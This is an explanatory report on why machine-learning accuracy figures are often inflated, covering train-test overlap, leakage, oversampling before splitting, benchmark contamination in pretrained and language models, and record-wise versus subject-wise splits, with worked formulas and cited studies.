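# Inflated accuracy estimates in machine learning from train-test overlap and evaluation design

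## What does an accuracy figure claim, and when can it be trusted?

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. Its accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly. Developers need to know its accuracy on future cases, which they can't measure in advance, so they estimate it by testing the classifier on past cases whose answers they already know. These estimates are often too high. Information about the test cases may have reached the model while it was being built, the developer may have tried many versions and reported the best score, or the test cases may differ from those the classifier is used on in practice.

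### Classifiers, labels and the three sets of data

A classifier uses features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of each pixel in an image. The correct answer for a case is its label. In supervised learning, a program takes many cases with both features and labels and searches for a function that turns features into labels. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the model's parameters, which this search sets (such as the weight on each feature in a linear formula), from its hyperparameters, which the developer must fix by hand or tune by trying several values.

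Developers need three separate sets of data: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions of it, and a test set to estimate the performance of the chosen version. A common split is 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing, though the right split depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is. The cases on which people will rely on the classifier are its population of use. A hospital that reads "92% accurate" on a pneumonia detector takes the figure as a claim about how the detector will perform on its own next patients, and the test has to support that claim.

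### Why the training data cannot supply the figure

The problem is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores the training cases, with no fitting in the usual sense, and gives each new case the label of the stored case with the most similar features.

Suppose a developer records the height, weight and blood pressure of 1,000 people and labels each person by a coin toss, so the measurements carry no information about the labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the label of the closest stored match, scores 100% when tested on the same 1,000 people, because each person's closest match is their own record. (Two people with identical measurements and different labels would lower the score slightly.) Meila (2022) notes in *Prediction Concepts*, a set of lecture notes, that the method fits any dataset perfectly for this reason. On 1,000 new people labelled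 the same way, the classifier copies the label of a different person and is right about half the time.

Most models sit somewhere between this one and a model that ignores its training labels altogether, and a standard result in statistics gives the size of the gap. Code the labels as 0 and 1, keep the N training cases, and imagine drawing fresh labels for them. The error rate on the fresh labels exceeds the error rate on the original ones, on average, by

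gap = (2/N) × the sum over all N cases of Cov(predicted label, actual label).

The covariance measures how strongly a case's own label influences its prediction. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the prediction is the label, so each covariance equals the variance of a fair coin, which is 1/4. The sum is N/4 and the gap is 1/2, which accounts for the whole drop from 100% to 50%. A rule that ignored the labels would have a covariance of zero and no gap. So the more flexible the model, the weaker the evidence its training accuracy provides.

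### What accuracy counts, and what it leaves out

Even when measured on new cases, a single accuracy percentage leaves out a lot. For example, a hypothetical screening test might be given to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
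| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight out of this table, which is known as a confusion table:

- Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 890/1,000 = 89%.
- Sensitivity, the share of ill people who trigger an alarm: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of healthy people who do not: TN / (TN + FP) = 810/900 = 90%.
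- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170, or about 47%.

A classifier that called everyone healthy would reach 90% accuracy on these people, one point better, but its sensitivity would be zero. When one class is much larger than the other, always predicting the larger one gives high accuracy, a problem that Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) list among the recurring faults of applied work in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

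Most classifiers produce a score rather than a bare yes or no, and the user sets a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people and alarms more healthy ones, so sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

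AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

If two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.3, there are four ill–healthy pairs. The ill person scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers often measure inflation in AUC. Some write a rise from 0.75 to 0.77 as 0.02, and others as 2 percentage points. The AUC describes only the ranking, so a classifier with a high AUC can still produce more false alarms than true ones at the threshold a clinic picks.

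### Held-out tests and cross-validation

The plainest remedy for the nearest-neighbour problem is to hold some cases back.

1. The developer shuffles the labelled cases and sets some aside as the test set, say 200 out of 1,000.
2. On the remaining 800 the developer fits candidate models, using part of the 800 as a validation set to compare them.
3. The developer picks one model and makes no further changes to it.
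4. The chosen model classifies the 200 test cases, and the developer reports the share it gets right.

An accuracy figure is subject to chance because it comes from a limited number of test cases. For an accuracy a measured on n independent cases, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), so 80% on 200 cases has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. When the outcome is rare, the margin can be much wider than the size of the test set suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a published model for predicting civil wars whose test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUC was 0.85, and they calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Chance error is as likely to lower a figure as to raise it, and it shrinks as test cases are added. The errors covered in the rest of this report tend to raise the figure, and adding test cases does not shrink them.

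Holding back 200 cases out of 1,000 is affordable. Holding back 20 out of 100 hurts twice, since the model has less to train on and the test is very noisy. Cross-validation gets more out of a small dataset by letting every case take a turn in the test set. With k = 5:

1. The developer splits the data at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. The developer puts fold 1 aside and fits the model, from scratch, on folds 2 to 5.
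3. That model classifies the cases in fold 1, and the developer records its score.
4. The developer discards the model and repeats the procedure with fold 2 aside, then fold 3, and so on.
5. The average of the five scores is the estimate.

Sasse and colleagues describe it as standard practice to repeat the whole cross-validation run several times with different random splits and average across the runs, so that the result does not depend on one lucky split. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which has as many folds as cases, and the bootstrap, which resamples cases with replacement, are related methods. The five models of a run are by-products, and the developer normally fits a final model on all the data afterwards. The cross-validated figure therefore describes a procedure for making models more than the particular model that people will use. Cross-validation also works only if each round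 repeats every step that draws on the data, including the choice of features.

Developers also use cross-validation to choose between models. They run it once for each hyperparameter setting and keep the setting with the highest score. Sasse and colleagues point out that a problem arises when that score is also used as the estimate of performance. Their principle is that a decision made on data needs to be checked on other data that played no part in it. Nested cross-validation applies this principle. An outer loop sets one fold aside, an inner cross-validation does all the tuning and selection on the remaining folds, and only the selected model is tested on the outer fold.

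### Inflation

Inflation is the difference between two quantities:

inflation = reported performance − performance of the same model in the population of use.

If a paper reports 92% accuracy and the model is right for 81% of real patients, the inflation is 11 points. Inflation can be negative, and Sasse and colleagues allow for mistakes that make an estimate too pessimistic, but it is usually positive. Readers can find the reported figure in the paper, but they can't calculate the inflation unless someone measures the model's performance in use.

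Researchers who want to study the size of particular mistakes therefore use a substitute. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran each model twice on the same split of the same data, once with a deliberate mistake and once without, and defined inflation as the first AUC minus the second. Eight datasets, five mistakes, three kinds of model and five random splits gave 600 such pairs. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, made the same kind of subtraction across 2,047 datasets. The design isolates the effect of one mistake very well, because everything else stays fixed. It measures something narrower than inflation as defined above, however:

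reported − true = (reported − clean) + (clean − true).

Paired experiments measure only the first bracket. On the second, Roth notes that true performance can be computed for synthetic data but not observed for real data, and that the "clean" run also has faults. It may report the best of several candidate models, and random folds can put related records in both the training and test data. Both faults raise the clean figure, so Roth treats the measured effects of selecting models by their test scores as lower bounds. Cross-validation also lowers the figure slightly, because each model trains on less data than the final one, but this should matter little for the larger datasets in such collections.

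### When the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over repeated draws of the test set, even though any single draw may miss. A held-out test can achieve this. If the finished model's accuracy in the population of use is a, then it has probability a of correctly classifying a case drawn at random from that population, provided the case had no influence on the model. The expected score over n such cases is therefore also a. This argument requires three conditions, and each way of inflating an estimate violates one of them: the test cases come from the population of use, the model was built independently of them, and the developer looked at the score once rather than picking it from several.

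If the test set leaves out the difficult patients, or comes from one hospital when the classifier will serve another, the expected score is the accuracy on a different group of people from those the classifier will be used on. Features recorded too late also make the test data unrepresentative, but this is harder to notice. For example, a test record may contain an entry that a doctor made after the diagnosis, which in real use would still be blank when the classifier has to make its prediction. Even if the test patients are typical, their records then differ from those the classifier will receive.

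The simplest way for independence to fail is for the training data to contain test cases or copies of them, as in the coin-flip example. Independence can also fail without any copying. Sasse and colleagues give the example of a brain-imaging dataset that includes twins and siblings. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test case is close to a noisy duplicate of a training case. Preparing all the data together before splitting it can have a similar effect, because the test cases then influence the data the model trains on.

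A test set loses its value when the developer consults it repeatedly, even if every case in it is representative and new. If two classifiers guess at random on the same 100 balanced cases, each has an expected score of 50%, but the higher of the two scores averages about 53%. A developer who reports only the higher score therefore overstates accuracy by about three points on average, and the overstatement grows as more versions are tried. There is some disagreement about how strictly to limit reuse. Roth favours an "assess-once" rule that forbids any reuse of the test set within a session. Roth also describes an alternative, the "reusable holdout" of Dwork and colleagues from 2015, which permits repeated access through a mechanism that limits how much each use can reveal. The assess-once rule is less flexible but easier for software to enforce.

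A poorly chosen metric can mislead without breaking any of these conditions. The 90% accuracy that comes from calling everyone healthy is an unbiased estimate, but it makes the classifier look better than it is because accuracy was the wrong thing to estimate.

### What counts as leakage

Many of these faults are called leakage, though researchers disagree on how broadly the term applies. Most later work starts from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), which defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the task. A patient's list of medicines is a fair feature for predicting next year's hospital admissions, but a poor one for predicting high blood pressure if the list includes drugs that treat it. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ask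 modellers to state their goal explicitly, and recommend a "learn-predict separation" between the data used to build a model and the data used to try it out. In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) still found no widely shared formal definition of leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the features and the target that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. Drawing on reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers, they sort it into three main categories. The first is a lack of clean separation between training and test data, which includes having no test set, pre-processing or selecting features on both sets together, and duplicates across the split. The second is the use of illegitimate features, such as the blood-pressure drugs. They don't subdivide this category, because judging whether a feature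 is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular field. The third is a test set that doesn't come from the distribution the scientific claim is about. This category includes test data that predate the training data, related records on both sides of the split, and biased sampling. An autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, is an example of biased sampling.

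Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because it has the same cause, a spurious correlation, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. This is reasonable for a checklist for authors, but it makes leakage depend on how broad a paper's claims are. A pneumonia model tested on X-rays from one hospital would have leakage if its developers made claims about hospitals in general, but not if they made the claims only about that hospital, even with the same data and code. Sampling bias also needs a different remedy. A developer can fix a contaminated split by redoing the analysis, but needs new data to fix an unrepresentative test set.

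For these reasons, this report uses "leakage" in the narrower sense of building or testing a model with information that would not be available when it makes real predictions. Like Sasse and colleagues, we count related records on both sides of a split as leakage. A mismatched test set, whose cases differ systematically from the population of use, is a separate fault. Neither fault always inflates the reported figure. Computing the average and spread of each feature from all the data before splitting is strictly leakage, but in Sharma's experiments it changed the AUC by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average. Conversely, the autism study could have split its data without leakage and still have reported a figure that no clinic would obtain.

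## What happens when test cases are also in the training data?

A model trained on a test case can return the label it memorised for that case. The nearest-neighbour classifier in the coin-toss example does this by design, because it stores its training records. Most other models do not store them, but a flexible model can fit individual records so closely that it reproduces their labels when tested on them, even if those labels are wrong or random.

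### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose a share q of the test cases also appears in the training data. Let m be the model's accuracy on those cases and a its accuracy on new ones. The score on the whole test set is the weighted average

observed accuracy = q·m + (1 − q)·a.

Take a classifier that gets 70% of new cases right and remembers every case it has seen, so that a = 0.70 and m = 1. If 20% of the test cases are copies, the observed accuracy is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76. Subtracting a from both sides gives

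inflation = q·(m − a),

which here is 0.20 × 0.30, or six points. Inflation is therefore small if few cases overlap, and also if the model does nearly as well on new cases as on old ones. A classifier that is right on 98% of new cases can gain two points at most, however many copies the test set contains.

Anyone who knows q and m can run the calculation backwards:

a = (observed accuracy − q·m) / (1 − q) = (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.70.

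If m is unknown, setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of a. A developer who has a list of the overlapping cases doesn't need the formula, because they can delete those cases and score the model on the rest.

The weighted average holds by arithmetic for the cases in any given test set, but treating a as the accuracy in the population where the model will be used requires further assumptions. One is that the overlapping cases are about as hard as the others, since otherwise removing them changes the difficulty of the test. Another is that training on the copies leaves the model's accuracy on all other cases unchanged, which is false for some language models. The formula also treats each test case as either overlapping or not, but many copies are inexact, so q depends on how similar two records must be to count as overlapping.

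### Duplicates in image collections

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two heavily used image benchmarks of the 2010s, each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both were drawn from a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered through search engines. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image. One person then inspected the closest pairs by eye. The test images with a match in the training set numbered 286 (2.9%) in CIFAR-10 and 891 (8.9%) in CIFAR-100. Most were near duplicates, meaning the same photograph after a shift, a stretch or a change of colour, which a search for identical pixels would miss. An earlier group had put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%, more than twice as high, so the measured overlap can depend heavily on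 who does the counting.

We can check the formula against these counts. ResNet-110, a standard network of the time, misclassified 26.1% of the full CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% of the images with a match in the training set. With q = 0.089, the formula gives an error rate of 28.3% on the remaining images. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with fresh images from the same source and measured an error rate of 29.2%. Overlap accounts for roughly 2.3 points of the 3.2-point increase. The rest seems to come from the replacement images, since the network must have misclassified nearly 40% of them to reach 29.2% overall. They were probably harder than the images that stayed, even though Barz and Denzler inspected each one by hand to avoid such a shift.

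Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Only two networks swapped places in the ranking, on CIFAR-10, where they had been 0.01 points apart. The effect was smaller still in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which trained a family of models on an image collection called JFT-300M. The paper found fewer than 50,000 images in JFT-300M that matched any of its test images, and removing near duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results.

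Near duplicates can also make one model look better than another when it isn't. *Refnd* (2026) compared a linear model and a neural network that made predictions from the sequences of peptides (short protein chains). Under a random split, which left very similar sequences on both sides, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.60 for the linear model and 0.66 for the neural network. Under a split that kept similar sequences together, both correlations fell to about 0.51. How much a model gains from duplicates depends partly on the algorithm, as a later section shows.

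### Oversampling before the split

Developers sometimes create the overlap themselves. When one class is rare, a model can do well in training by neglecting it, so developers often add examples of that class. The crude way is to copy existing records. A popular alternative, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), makes new ones. It takes a rare-class record x, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same class, and places a synthetic record at a random point on the line between them:

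new record = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Oversampling with synthetic records, as in SMOTE, does not contaminate the test set if the developer applies it only to the training set. If the developer applies it to the whole dataset and splits afterwards, some synthetic training records sit close to a test record and carry its label. Other synthetic records land in the test set, while the records that produced them may be in the training set. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* by generating 10,000 points with five random features and labelling a random 10% of them positive. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on the "held-out" data when they applied SMOTE before the split, compared with 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

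Vandewiele and colleagues wanted to explain why many machine-learning studies reported near-perfect scores in predicting premature birth, when doctors are far from being able to predict it. They found 24 studies that used the same public dataset, available since 2008, of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the muscle of the uterus. Each recording came from a different pregnancy, of which 262 went to term and 38 ended early. They judged the evaluation sound in only three studies. Eight had tested on a subset of the data without giving a reason, two had cut recordings into segments that might fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, and eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting.

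Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven, and ran each with oversampling before and after the split. Six of the original studies had reported an AUC for the full dataset (ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE):

| Classifier and oversampling method | Reported AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
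| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

The reported AUCs average 0.96 and the corrected ones 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across the eleven studies, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and the best result after trying 19 oversampling methods was 0.65. Oversampling helped when done properly, but usually by only a few points.

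The diagnosis is an inference, because the original papers did not always describe their methods fully. Where details were missing, Vandewiele and colleagues made the most favourable assumptions they could, but they came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before splitting the data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) later showed that readers can sometimes detect the same fault without reproducing the models, by checking whether the published scores are arithmetically possible for a test on these 300 recordings.

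Kapoor and Narayanan class oversampling before the train-test split as a pre-processing error. An experiment in Roy's *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) suggests that it inflates scores because synthetic records made from test cases enter the training data. The experiment used records of 7,043 telephone customers, a standard dataset for predicting who will cancel. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, by an average of 13.1 points across ten kinds of classifier. The inflation disappeared when Roy kept the faulty order but replaced SMOTE with class weighting, which makes mistakes on the rare class count for more and adds no records. About 36% of the synthetic training records were interpolated from at least one test record. This is the share expected by chance if a fifth of the data were in the test set, because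 each synthetic record has two parents and the probability that at least one is a test record is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Readers often cannot tell whether a study made this mistake. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 methods papers. Of these, 34 state that oversampling was limited to the training data, and 36 do not specify. In the remaining paper, the number of synthetic records implies that the researchers oversampled the full dataset before splitting it.

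### Pretrained models

In all these cases the developer had both the training and test data and could have compared them. Many classifiers now start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a huge collection of text, images or tables, often from the public web. Even if a developer splits a public dataset perfectly, the test cases may already have been in the pretraining data. Few organisations publish that data, so outsiders usually can't check for overlap.

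**Tables.** Tabula-8B is an exception. Its makers took a general language model and trained it further on about four million tables from the web to make predictions about tabular data of any kind. They published these tables and acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might be among them, but expected little effect. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the training tables for the datasets on which the model scored best. One of these datasets describes 753 women in the United States, and the task is to predict whether each was in the labour force. All 753 rows were in the training tables, with the answers included. Some column names differed, such as "kids618" in the test set and "k618" in the training data, but the values were the same. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this dataset. Eight of its ten highest-scoring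 datasets had some form of contamination.

To estimate how much this mattered, Gorla and Puduppully built a control from the same underlying language model. They trained it on general instructions and on examples of one answer format, in which the model picks the quarter of the range that a number falls in, but not on the four million tables. They then compared the two models on datasets in that format. Tabula-8B beat the control by 17.9 points on 12 stock-market and financial datasets, whose contents are widely available online, but was 0.1 points behind on 14 other datasets. This pattern would be expected if memorization explained the lead, although financial data may differ from the rest in other ways. Gorla and Puduppully could not search the whole training collection either, so they can't rule out overlap with the other 14 datasets.

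Models that answer questions about digitised tissue slides learn mostly from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the main test sets come from the same archive. Its barcodes identify the hospital, patient and slide. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used these barcodes to compare eight training collections with four test sets. The training part of one collection, WSI-Bench, contained between 83% and 100% of the patients in each test set, with the lowest figure for WSI-Bench's own. Another benchmark, WSI-VQA, separated patients properly, but every hospital in its test set had also supplied training slides. This overlap matters because staining and scanning differ between hospitals. A simple classifier could recognise the hospital from the features that two widely used models extract from a slide, with an AUC of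 0.96 to 0.98.

The evidence that this overlap inflates scores is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Zhang and colleagues ran a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on a test set that includes both patients from its training data and new ones. In four breakdowns of the results, it scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the familiar patients. But the groups of unseen cases were small, at 14 to 58, and the breakdowns appear to reuse the same 58. In the largest comparison, the model scored 65.9% on familiar patients and 62.1% on new ones, and the 95% margin on that difference is more than 13 points either way. Zhang and colleagues concede that their estimate is imprecise. They also point out that the highest published scores come from models with heavy overlap, but scores do not closely follow the amount of overlap. On the same test set, a model trained on none of its patients scored 81.2%, close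 to the 82.5% of WSI-LLaVA, which had 92% overlap. Another model with 94% overlap scored 46.5%.

DUD-E is a drug discovery benchmark. For each protein, a model has to rank "actives", compounds known to act on the protein, above a much larger set of decoys. In *When Does Context Help?*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) pretrained a model on ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, and checked how many of the DUD-E actives for ten proteins were also in ChEMBL.

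| Protein | Actives in DUD-E | Share also in ChEMBL | AUC of the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | 333 | 99.1% | 0.686 |
| EGFR | 4,032 | 97.2% | 0.965 |
| FXA | 445 | 92.6% | 0.854 |
| DRD2 | 3,223 | 89.9% | 0.984 |
| HDAC2 | 238 | 46.6% | 0.928 |
| JAK2 | 153 | 37.9% | 0.908 |
| ESR1 | 627 | 18.5% | 0.909 |
| BACE1 | 485 | 13.4% | 0.656 |
| ADRB2 | 447 | 3.8% | 0.775 |
| PPARG | 723 | 1.2% | 0.835 |

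On average, 50% of test actives are also in the training data, compared with only 0.08% of decoys. This imbalance is itself a problem because a model could rank actives above decoys by giving a high score to every compound in its training data. It also lets the mixture formula apply to AUC. If q is the share of test actives that are also in the training data, and hardly any decoys are, the AUC is q times the chance that one of these actives outranks a decoy, plus 1 − q times the chance that a new active does.

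Yet the AUCs in the table are only loosely related to the overlap, and CYP3A4, which has the most overlap, has the second-lowest AUC. Cheng and Zhang counted a compound as overlapping if it appeared in ChEMBL with any level of activity. Of the 5,504 ChEMBL records for CYP3A4, only 67 pass the threshold for "active". So nearly all of the 333 test compounds were in the database, but for most of them it did not supply the correct test answer. In the formula, q was close to 1 and m may have been no higher than a. The number of shared records is an upper limit on how many answers a model could have memorised, and the true number may be far lower.

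### Language model benchmarks

Researchers call this overlap "contamination" when it occurs in language models. These models train on so much web text that it is likely to include published test questions, often with their answers. How much this raises a model's test score depends heavily on how many copies of the questions are in the training data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained with up to ten copies scored about as badly as models trained with none. At around 100 copies, roughly 2% of the training text for the largest model, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers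 in them, scores fell back to the level of the clean models, so the models had memorised solutions without getting better at solving problems.

Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect by diluting the copies. Schaeffer and colleagues note that *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt et al., 2024) had found the same for multiple-choice tests. All of this makes it hard to guess m for a commercial model, even when the test set is known to be in its training data. The models in the MATH experiment were also tiny, with at most 344 million parameters. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but fresh text also reduced their advantage more readily.

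Contamination can also leave comparisons between models intact. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' scores on the original questions of four benchmarks with their scores on reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions had an average advantage of about 19 points on the original wording, while models trained only on the legitimate training questions had none. Among 47 publicly released models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the median advantage was zero and 95% of the values were below 3.5 points. The largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ranking the models by the reworded questions instead of the originals moved no model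 by more than three places.

This is reassuring for anyone choosing between those models, but less so for someone who needs to know how often a model will be right, because contamination that all models share raises every score without changing the ranking. Xiao and Cheng also found in their own calibration that the method failed to detect any of the models trained on the reworded questions, because those models showed no advantage on the originals.

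### What string matching misses and what fresh tests can show

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for strings from the test set, such as 13 consecutive words (GPT-3) or 50 consecutive characters (GPT-4). Searching all the training data this way catches verbatim copies, but it can miss a table with renamed columns, a paraphrased question, or a program with renamed variables.

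Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination gets past filters. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question that still teach a model what it needs to solve it. They converted 260 gigabytes of training text into numerical vectors, picked out the passages most similar to each test question, and used another language model to judge whether the pairs matched. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP. They also found at least 49.5% of the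 test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one stage of training. Olmo's makers had filtered their data but missed these puzzles, and have since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points both on the half with duplicates and on the half without. When only 4 of every 10,000 training items were duplicates, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. They wrote the MuSR duplicates themselves because they found none in the data they searched. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy less, by 2 points on the half with duplicates and 7 on the other.

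These gains on untouched questions contradict an assumption of the mixture formula. If training on copies of some questions also raises accuracy on the rest, the a in the formula overstates general ability. Deleting the overlapping questions and scoring the remainder then removes only part of the inflation.

Training data can contain the answer to a test case even when it doesn't contain the test case. One of Tabula-8B's best results was on naming the day of the week for each workout in an exercise-bike company's records. Gorla and Puduppully found none of these records in the training tables. But a search for one of the dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday" returned 844 matches in unrelated tables, including one of transit delays in Toronto. The model could have learned the day from such tables instead of calculating it. Testing it on workouts dated after the training data ended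 would show whether it can do the calculation.

Fresh test cases, which people write or collect after the training data is complete, avoid the problem of searching for overlap. Xiao and Cheng used newly written questions as a second check. They could identify the models that had trained on reworded test questions because those models scored 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on the new ones. In drug discovery, Cheng and Zhang trained their model on data up to 2020 and tested it on compounds from 2021 to 2024. Its AUC was 0.843, close to its 0.850 on DUD-E, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that overlap had no effect.

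A lower score on fresh cases does not prove contamination, because the new cases may be harder, as the replacement images for CIFAR-100 seem to have been. Xiao and Cheng found the same problem with HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions. Rewording its questions lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 points. To correct for this, Xiao and Cheng subtracted the drop of a model they took to be uncontaminated, which is possible only if such a model exists.

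An equal score on fresh cases does not rule out contamination either, because the spillover that Spiesberger and colleagues found would also raise scores on new questions in the style of an old benchmark. Detecting that spillover requires a different benchmark of the same ability. Their models mostly showed no gain on such benchmarks, but the comparison for MuSR is weak because the benchmark paired with it was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing gives about 24%. Whether the spillover counts as inflation depends on the cases the model will be used for. A company that wants short Python functions like those in MBPP gets a real improvement from a model trained on them, but someone who reads the same score as a measure of general programming ability will overestimate the model.

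## Why do random splits fail when records are related?

Many datasets hold several records per person. A ten-minute brain recording, for example, yields 300 two-second segments. Segments from one person resemble each other much more than they resemble anyone else's, even though none is a copy of another. A record-wise split assigns each record to the training or test set at random, so almost everyone has records in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records in the same set.

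If each person has a single diagnosis, a model can do well on a record-wise split by matching a test record to the person it came from and returning that person's diagnosis. Researchers call this identity confounding. Ordinary features are often distinctive enough to identify a person without a name or ID number. The same thing can happen when records share a hospital, time period, protein family or location.

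### Recognising the person instead of the disease

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) use an example of four imaginary people to explain the problem. Each person walks at a constant speed and contributes ten records, and a classifier has to use the speed to identify who has Parkinson's disease.

| Walking speed | Diagnosis | Record-wise result | Subject-wise result |
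|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Healthy | Right | Right |
| 0.6 m/s | Parkinson's | Right | Wrong |
| 0.4 m/s | Healthy | Right | Wrong |
| 0.2 m/s | Parkinson's | Right | Right |

In the record-wise test, the classifier has nine other records with exactly the same speed and the correct diagnosis, so it scores 100%. In the subject-wise test it has only the other three people to learn from. The best it can do is a general rule that slow walkers have Parkinson's, which fails for the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so it scores about 50%. (A nearest-neighbour classifier would get all four wrong, because everyone's closest neighbour in speed has the other diagnosis. Subject-wise results can be erratic when there are very few people.)

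Saeb and colleagues then simulated data in which they controlled how much people differ. Leaving aside a small term common to everyone, each feature had the form

feature = a × disease + b × person + c × record,

where "disease" is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, "person" is a random number that stays the same across a person's records, and "record" is a new random number each time. With few people, raising b hardly changed the record-wise error but sharply raised the subject-wise error. They also tested every trained model on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the error on these people, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, since a larger group makes individuals harder to tell apart.

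They found a similar gap in real data from 30 people who each carried a phone while doing six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. The subject-wise error in recognising the activity was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30. The record-wise error was about 2% however many people they included. Everyone did all six activities, so a model could not identify the activity just by recognising the person, but it could still learn how a particular person climbs stairs.

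Of 62 published studies that made clinical predictions from phones or wearable sensors, 28 used record-wise splits. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in studies that used subject-wise splits. The studies covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### Evidence from brain and heart recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) analyzed EEG from 15 people recorded four times over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in common EEG features, while changes from one session to the next accounted for only 2.4%.

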